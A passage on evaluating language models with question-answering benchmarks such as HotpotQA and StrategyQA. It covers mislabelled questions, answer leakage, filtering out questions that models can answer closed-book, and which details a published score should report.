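Tao and colleagues' three models averaged 81% on HotpotQA, which may be close to the practical maximum. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed 66 questions as badly written or ambiguous and corrected the answers to another 6. Together these make up 29% of the sample.

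Most of the 66 faulty questions made sense. In the reading sets, questions were usually faulty because they were too open for anyone to list every acceptable answer. The true number may be higher than 66, because a faulty question went unnoticed if every model gave the recorded answer.

Across the models tested, all from January 2025 or earlier, 91% of the errors on the original 250 questions came from faults in the benchmark. On the 184 questions left after cleaning, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and the weakest model, Mistral Small, made 10. A perfect score on 184 questions is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%, so the cleaned set can identify unreliable models but can't rank the best ones.

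Vendrow and colleagues argue that researchers retire benchmarks too early. When scores level off at around 90–95%, researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and don't examine the genuine mistakes among them. On most of the study's 15 cleaned benchmarks, though not on HotpotQA, even the best models still made some genuine mistakes.

### Leaked questions and remembered facts

All the older sets are online with their answers, and Kabra and colleagues warn that benchmarks become more prone to leakage as developers train models on more of the internet. A model that answers correctly closed-book may have seen the question, which is leakage, or may only know the facts. Asking each step separately can help distinguish the two, because a model that has only seen the question may fail on the steps.

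A builder who wants to test reading can remove both kinds of question. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember long texts, three models from OpenAI and Google first tried all 1,604 questions without any text and with permission to decline. *RECON* then dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The remaining 1,414 are a cleaner test of reading for now, but the filter has to be rerun because later models will know more. The three models' closed-book score on these questions is artificially low, because the filter kept only questions that at most one of them had answered correctly.

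This filter doesn't suit StrategyQA, where recalling facts is a legitimate way to answer and two of three models would often get the right answer by guessing.

Training on a benchmark's own training questions affects comparisons, though it is not leakage. In *PhantomEnvironments*, agents trained on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, did better on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue than agents trained in fictional worlds. On question sets based on newer copies of Wikipedia, that advantage narrowed for every model and disappeared for the Qwen models.

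A fixed copy of Wikipedia keeps outdated gold answers valid, but a system tested that way gets no credit for finding newer information.

### What to report with a score

Readers can interpret a score only if they know which questions it covers and what the model received. A report should name the dataset, version and split, and give the number of questions and how they were chosen. Publishing the question identifiers makes later comparison possible. The report should also state whether the prompt contained passages, facts, steps or units. For a system that searches, it should name the search engine or the collection and its date, and give the number of results the model could read.

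The model's settings matter just as much. They include its exact version, the prompt with its worked examples, the number of chains or attempts per question, and whether the model could write out its reasoning. If its developers trained it on the benchmark's training questions, the report should mention that too.

A report should name the scorer and any model judge, give their versions, and state the rule for answers such as "Unknown". Each score should appear with its margin of error and the floor on the same questions. For benchmarks that test reading, the report should also include the closed-book score. Publishing the individual answers lets others apply a different metric or remove questions later found to be faulty.

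Most of this fits in a few lines. An entry for Yoran and colleagues' StrategyQA result could read: "Accuracy was 72.5% on the 490 official test questions (95% margin ±4.0 points; always answering 'no' scores 53.9%). The model was code-davinci-002, with five chains per question and the top Google result for each step from searches aimed at Wikipedia. A random 'yes' or 'no' replaced missing and 'Unknown' answers."
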